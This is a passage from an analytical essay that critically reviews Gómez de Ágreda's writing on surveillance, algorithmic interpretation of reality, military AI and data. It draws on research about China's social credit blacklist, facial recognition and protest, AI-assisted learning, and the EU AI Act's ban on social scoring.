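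Individuals are more likely to feel the effects of a blacklist that the courts have run since 2013. It names people who have failed to obey a judgment, most often by not paying a debt that the court believes they can afford. They cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and they have trouble borrowing money. Fortune (2019) reported that the courts had blocked more than 17 million flights and 5 million high-speed train journeys by the end of 2018. Those figures count journeys, so one debtor may account for many. According to the Supreme People's Court, the courts made about 2.46 million new entries in 2024, 23 per cent fewer than the year before, and 2.82 million people or firms came off the list.

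Reyes Vásquez and colleagues give a longer list of penalties, including limits on hotels, jobs, property and higher education, and a list of rewards that runs from cheaper public transport to greater visibility on dating apps. They take both from a 2020 paper by Brett Aho and Roberta Duffield. The lists combine measures that different authorities and companies have tried in different places, and no one person faces all of them. The dating benefit, for example, came from Sesame Credit, a commercial scheme run by an affiliate of Alibaba. Reyes Vásquez and colleagues themselves analysed 16 documents, six of them official. This is a good way to learn what the government intends, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone enforces it.

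Much of the system deals with companies. More than 33 million had scores by 2022, according to the same article, and a firm with a bad record may face more paperwork, more expensive loans and exclusion from public contracts. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, who reviewed the system for the German research institute MERICS in 2021, also found that it dealt mainly with businesses.

This casts doubt on the sentence in the 2021 article. A country with frequent food scandals, widespread fraud and courts that struggle to collect debts has practical reasons to publish lists of offenders, regardless of its people's beliefs about heaven. The system seems to reflect distrust between strangers more than trust in the Party. In Genia Kostka's 2018 survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users, about 80 per cent approved of social credit schemes, though respondents in an authoritarian country may be cautious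 about expressing disapproval.

The blacklist threatens freedom mainly through the court rulings that put people on it. Liu Hu, a journalist who investigated corruption, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because he had been put on the list after losing a defamation case. A court that punishes honest reporting can thus also restrict a reporter's travel. This is closer to Orwell's kind of control than to Huxley's, since Liu knew what he thought and what was stopping him.

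### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that surveillance helps the Chinese government comes from research on cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras to use with it in the quarter after unrest in their area.

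It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because police buy these systems where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest for reasons unrelated to the police. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. Beraja made a stronger claim in an interview with Goitia in *IA-tocracia*, saying that conflict fell drastically wherever the police installed the devices.

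The study supports the more modest claim that the technology probably discourages some protests. Its count of unrest comes from news reports, and a local government that buys cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. The cameras also didn't prevent the November 2022 demonstrations in Beijing and Shanghai, which are among the most closely watched cities in the world. Police used phone data and cameras to trace participants.

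Companies gain from the arrangement too. Firms that won a facial recognition contract produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years, partly because the police gave them data on a scale that private customers could not. Beraja told Goitia that China sells the technology especially to autocracies and weak democracies that face unrest or fear it. He said the United States, Israel and Britain also export surveillance technology, but mostly to rich, established democracies.

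Later studies differ on how much the technology matters. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the Party relies above all on people, including police officers, neighbourhood officials and a huge network of informants, and that it had built much of this system before it had good cameras. *El Estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), an article in the Spanish edition of the *Journal of Democracy*, gives technology a larger role. It describes how police increasingly use AI for everything from gathering information to planning patrols, and how authorities now combine data across whole provinces. It also predicts that robots will arrest dissidents, a claim that deserves more caution than the rest.

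If the cameras do prevent protests, the government may lose useful information as a result, on Farrell and Shalizi's argument. Peter Lorentzen argued in 2013 that Beijing had tolerated small local protests partly because they exposed corrupt officials whom it could not easily monitor otherwise. Police can use cameras to identify people who protest, but the government can't learn from the footage what people were angry about if they were too frightened to come.

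## What he added after 2019, and what he proposes

In the texts he wrote after *Mundo Orwell*, Gómez de Ágreda worries more about machines that interpret the world for people than about surveillance. A police camera may frighten a protester into staying at home, but it doesn't change the protester's opinions.

### Handing over the interpretation of reality

He makes this case in *Un mundo falaz*, the later of his two TELOS essays, which probably dates from 2022 or soon after. He discusses deepfakes, Zoom disguises and early virtual-reality headsets but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and would have suited his argument.

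The essay starts with someone waiting for a friend. They used to write that they were on the terrace of the bar opposite, and now they send a close-up of a plate of croquettes. The picture lets the friend see the scene through the sender's eyes and shows that there is no great hurry. Gómez de Ágreda doesn't object to this, but he thinks people increasingly receive reality already interpreted by someone else.

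On social networks an algorithm does much of the interpreting. He gives two reasons why people let it. One is laziness, which is close to the love of comfort he described in 2019. The other, which is new, is that people want to escape responsibility for a mistake, even in their own eyes. That seems true of many workplaces. For example, a bank clerk who refuses a loan on the software's advice has an excuse if the decision turns out badly, but would have none after overruling the software.

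He also thinks people are rearranging the world to suit machines. Nobody has built a machine that reasons as humans do, so people present data in a form that suits existing machines, and the world comes to look like an Excel table. He says many sports seem to have turned into generators of statistics and places to sell hot dogs.

He repeated the point more strongly in *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (Flores-Vivar et al., 2023), written with Jesús Miguel Flores-Vivar and Jacinto Gómez-López of the Complutense University of Madrid. They write that people have simplified their own reasoning to match that of algorithms. They offer no measurement of this, and governments were fitting people into tables long before computers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how officials imposed permanent surnames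 to make people easier to tax and conscript.

Gómez de Ágreda's most serious worry in the TELOS essay is that someone could use what researchers have learned about the brain while trying to imitate it to take away people's freedom to choose. He presents this only as a possibility. Flores-Vivar and colleagues observe that crude edits and memes are still common in disinformation, and conclude that knowing an audience's weaknesses matters more than engineering. Their observation also suggests that propagandists don't need new brain science.

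### The person who pulls the trigger

Gómez de Ágreda writes that true freedom lies in the option, not in the action. His example is a person who pulls the trigger of a "killer robot" after a machine has done all the reasoning. The person feels powerful and remains responsible for the shot, but Gómez de Ágreda calls them a scapegoat. People who feel free because they have a lot of data that they neither gathered nor analysed are, in his view, slaves. By contrast, diners in a teppanyaki restaurant watch the chef cook, and part of their pleasure is in the preparation.

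The example doesn't quite fit the slogan, because the person with the robot has the option of refusing to fire. But they have no reason of their own for firing or refusing, and more options would not give them one. The example therefore supports a better claim, that people choose freely only if they can follow and check the reasoning behind what a machine recommends. They don't need to do all the reasoning themselves; if they did, nobody could freely take a doctor's advice.

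A case reported in April 2024 comes close to what Gómez de Ágreda describes. Yuval Abraham wrote in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had relied on a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli army disputed the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officer's description is right, humans contributed almost nothing to the decisions, even though they gave the final approval.

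Gómez de Ágreda had already proposed an answer with Claudio Feijóo, in an essay for *Ética y revolución digital* (2021), an issue of the journal Diecisiete on the ethics of digital technology. They took ten principles that a United Nations expert group had drawn up for autonomous weapons and asked which of them should apply to other AI. Two directly address the scapegoat problem. Humans should supervise a system throughout its design and use, not only at the final decision, and everyone involved should share responsibility for unlawful use. This is fairer to the person who fires the weapon, but it also allows the programmer, the buyer and the commander to blame one another.

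### Data as DNA

The essay with Feijóo also develops the idea that people are their data. In 2019 Gómez de Ágreda had compared data to flesh and bone, but in Diecisiete he and Feijóo compare it to DNA. The DNA comparison works much better, because a laboratory can copy a person's DNA and leave the person intact, yet whoever holds the copy knows something intimate about that person and their relatives.

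However, the comparison doesn't settle what people may do with their data, because people can regard something as part of themselves and still give it to a company. Millions of people have paid to send their saliva to 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. When it went bankrupt in 2025, the genetic data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets, and a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million.

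Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo define autonomy as the ability to think, decide and act independently, without influence from others. Nobody has ever been autonomous in this sense. Someone who changes their mind because of a friend's good argument has been influenced but is no less autonomous. The two men need a narrower definition, in which deception and pressure reduce autonomy but reasoned argument does not.

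From this definition they conclude that dignity depends on whether people can still exercise their own judgement, not on whether a technology kills. A headset that shows its wearer a false picture of the world therefore belongs in the same ethical debate as an armed robot. They expect such devices to put a permanent digital layer over the physical world and eventually replace it. People would then accept messages as their own perceptions, because they would no longer have to decode anything on a screen.

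The 2023 taxonomy rests on the same idea. It sorts military AI into four uses: presenting data to help people decide, producing content to influence them, acting directly on their senses or emotions, and guiding weapons. Flores-Vivar and colleagues think all four should receive similar treatment, whereas regulators and the public have concentrated on weapons. They are right that the other three get less attention, but there is good reason to deal with weapons first, because death is irreversible, while someone who has been deceived may find out and change course.

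### From half a dozen companies to three

These texts keep many of the ideas in *Mundo Orwell*. They still present war as a clash of wills and people as putting comfort before freedom and security, and they mention Huxley's soma alongside Orwell's controls. The TELOS essay and the two academic articles drop the comparison of phones with tobacco and make the same point by citing laziness and a taste for entertainment.

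The main addition concerns what companies do with data. Flores-Vivar and colleagues recall that a few years earlier people had worried about "surveillance capitalism", the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business that gathers data on people's behaviour to predict and sell it. The worry now, they say, is a synthetic reality tailored to each audience, an idea they take from the Spanish writer José María Lassalle, who calls it a digital capitalism of substitution. This extends Gómez de Ágreda's earlier complaint about personalised news. Argyle and colleagues' finding that tailored messages persuade little better than generic ones is a difficulty for both.

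His account of states has changed more. In 2019 he argued that digital companies had grown beyond the reach of national governments. In the 2023 article, the authors describe a symbiosis between governments and companies. Platforms collect the data on which states base their intelligence, and the authors say this explains the rise and survival of the great digital monopolies more than the market does. They add that some countries have shut out foreign platforms to favour local ones, and cite WeChat, Kakao and Naver. China did block WeChat's foreign rivals, but Kakao and Naver are South Korean and became dominant in a country where anyone may use WhatsApp or Google, although Seoul has long restricted the export of detailed map data.

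The article is also inconsistent about who can use these tools. At one point it says that sophisticated fakes help give states back a monopoly on one kind of force, almost as nuclear weapons did. A few pages later it says that commercial programs let nearly anyone make a realistic fake in a few clicks, a claim that later developments have supported much better.

They admit that the effect of influence operations on the 2016 American election remains unclear, but they think the reasonable suspicion that outsiders could interfere shaped the 2020 campaign. They also describe another effect that, like this suspicion, doesn't require profiling anyone. Other researchers call it the liar's dividend, meaning that once people know a video can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a real one.

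By September 2026 he was again focusing on the companies. The headline of El Plural's *Tres grandes tecnológicas tienen el control absoluto sobre la realidad* (2026), an interview about his new book, quotes him as saying that three big technology firms have absolute control over reality and more power than states. In 2019 he had counted half a dozen corporations. "Absolute" is hard to defend, because in August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked the social network X nationwide for defying court orders, and X returned in October only after paying its fines and appointing a legal representative. Smaller or poorer countries might not have been able to make X comply.

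The new book, *Un mundo falaz*, has a wider subject than the essay of the same name. Ariel, its publisher, says it covers the manipulation of thought, the struggle for digital, military and economic dominance, the rise of Asia and the decline of the classical democracies. Ariel also says that the question is now who defines the truth as well as who has power. These questions are nearly the same for Gómez de Ágreda, because he believes that companies are powerful because they decide what people see.

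### Whether relying on AI weakens judgement

The claim that people lose their own judgement when they delegate it is one of the few in these texts that researchers have tested directly. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested it with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They randomly assigned classes to three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only books and notes. The second could also use an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and the third used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. Afterwards everyone took an exam without any of these aids.

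During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those with only books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than the pupils with only books, though they didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring group did about as well as the pupils with only books.

This is close to Gómez de Ágreda's description of people who feel capable because they have answers they got without effort. But the harm disappeared when the designers changed what the chatbot would say, so it came from a way of using AI and not from AI itself. The pupils were also failing to learn a skill, whereas he says adults are giving up judgement they already have.

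There is some evidence of that too, from a Polish study published in 2025 of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth is also a narrower task than judging a news story or a politician.

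### What he would have people and governments do

His most practical advice in the TELOS essay is to ask, at least once a day, which data are missing. He thinks disinformation works partly by saturation, taking up so much of people's attention that they have none left for anything else. Asking this question is a good habit, but a difficult one, because a feed doesn't show what it leaves out. Readers would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in a newspaper they dislike.

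He thinks individuals need collective help. He told the Fundación Pablo VI in 2020 that civil society could press states and companies to take individual citizens into account only if the public became more aware of the value of data. A change Apple made in 2021 suggests that awareness may matter less than he thinks. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. A simple question at the right moment was enough for these people, without a campaign about the value of data. But the change came from a company, and one with its own advertising business.

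Gómez de Ágreda also wants states to protect their citizens' data, and *Mundo Orwell* ends by calling for regulation. His 2023 article makes this remedy look less reliable. If governments draw their intelligence from what platforms collect, a government that protects its citizens' data cuts off one of its own sources. Courts have less to lose by protecting data, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement for sending Europeans' data to the United States because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it.

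Feijóo and colleagues also proposed, in their 2021 article on China, that technology should serve democratic institutions. Taiwan tried something similar in 2015, when it used a program called Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber. Polis users vote on short statements written by other participants. The program has no reply button, so nobody can start a quarrel, and it shows which statements win support from groups that otherwise disagree. Several of these statements became part of the new rules. Only a few thousand people took part, and the government was free to ignore them, but the software used data on their opinions to help them find a common position.

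Since 2019, Gómez de Ágreda's work has moved towards defence. *Desinformación y defensa* (Aguado, de Haro de San Mateo and colleagues, 2024), a book he co-edited, brings together media scholars and military experts and calls for a democratic culture of defence centred on the citizen's sovereignty. That sovereignty is a good test for any such policy, because a security force that fights disinformation can easily end up fighting criticism. In April 2020, a general in Spain's Civil Guard said at a press conference that the force was working to minimise the climate of opinion against the government's handling of the pandemic. The interior minister called the remark a slip of the tongue.

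### Ethical codes, global rules and the European ban on social scoring

Gómez de Ágreda has little faith in ethical codes. In the 2020 interview he said they often hide an unwillingness to pass laws and turn into propaganda. Flores-Vivar and colleagues add that general AI codes, especially those written by institutions and companies, hardly mention military uses, perhaps to keep them out of sight while the industry grows. A year after the interview, Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo published an essay on ethical principles, but they meant these principles to come before legislation, not to replace it.

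He is not hopeful about worldwide rules either. He told the Fundación Pablo VI that countries were dividing the internet among themselves, so global regulation was unlikely in the short term. He thought limits on the use of autonomous weapons were more realistic than a ban, and recalled that the Second Lateran Council had condemned the crossbow in the twelfth century without effect. His view had not changed five years later. *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (León, Ramírez and Gómez, 2025), a report on hybrid and cognitive warfare, says that there is still no agreed global framework for governing AI.

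The European Union has meanwhile passed the AI Act, which bans public bodies and companies from using AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The ban applies if people are treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. An insurer that used a customer's unrelated spending records to set the price of life insurance could break the rule, but an ordinary credit check based on relevant financial data would not.

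The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and from that August companies could be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced a fine for social scoring yet. Many member states were late in naming the bodies to enforce the Act, which may be one reason. Another may be that few organisations in Europe were doing what the ban describes.

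The ban would probably miss much of what China does. The courts' blacklist of debtors records who has disobeyed a judgment, which needs no AI. In Henan, officials deliberately turned the depositors' health codes red, so the abuse didn't come from an algorithm's rating. In such cases, Europeans would have to rely on data protection law and ordinary courts. This worked in the Netherlands in February 2020, when a court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

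The ban also does not cover the kind of influence Gómez de Ágreda fears most. A platform that profiles someone to choose their news does not usually treat them badly in the sense the law requires. Another clause of the Act comes closer, banning AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A slightly worse-informed vote would be hard to classify as significant harm.

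Flores-Vivar and colleagues would blame this on regulating AI one use at a time, an approach they call unworkable and mistaken because the uses change so fast. They would rather look at the effects on society as a whole. But a court can fine a company only for a particular act that the law describes in advance, not for its effect on society as a whole. Their objection is stronger against the Act's exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under that exemption, a government that treats the shaping of opinion as warfare, as Gómez de Ágreda does, could use such systems outside the Act's rules.
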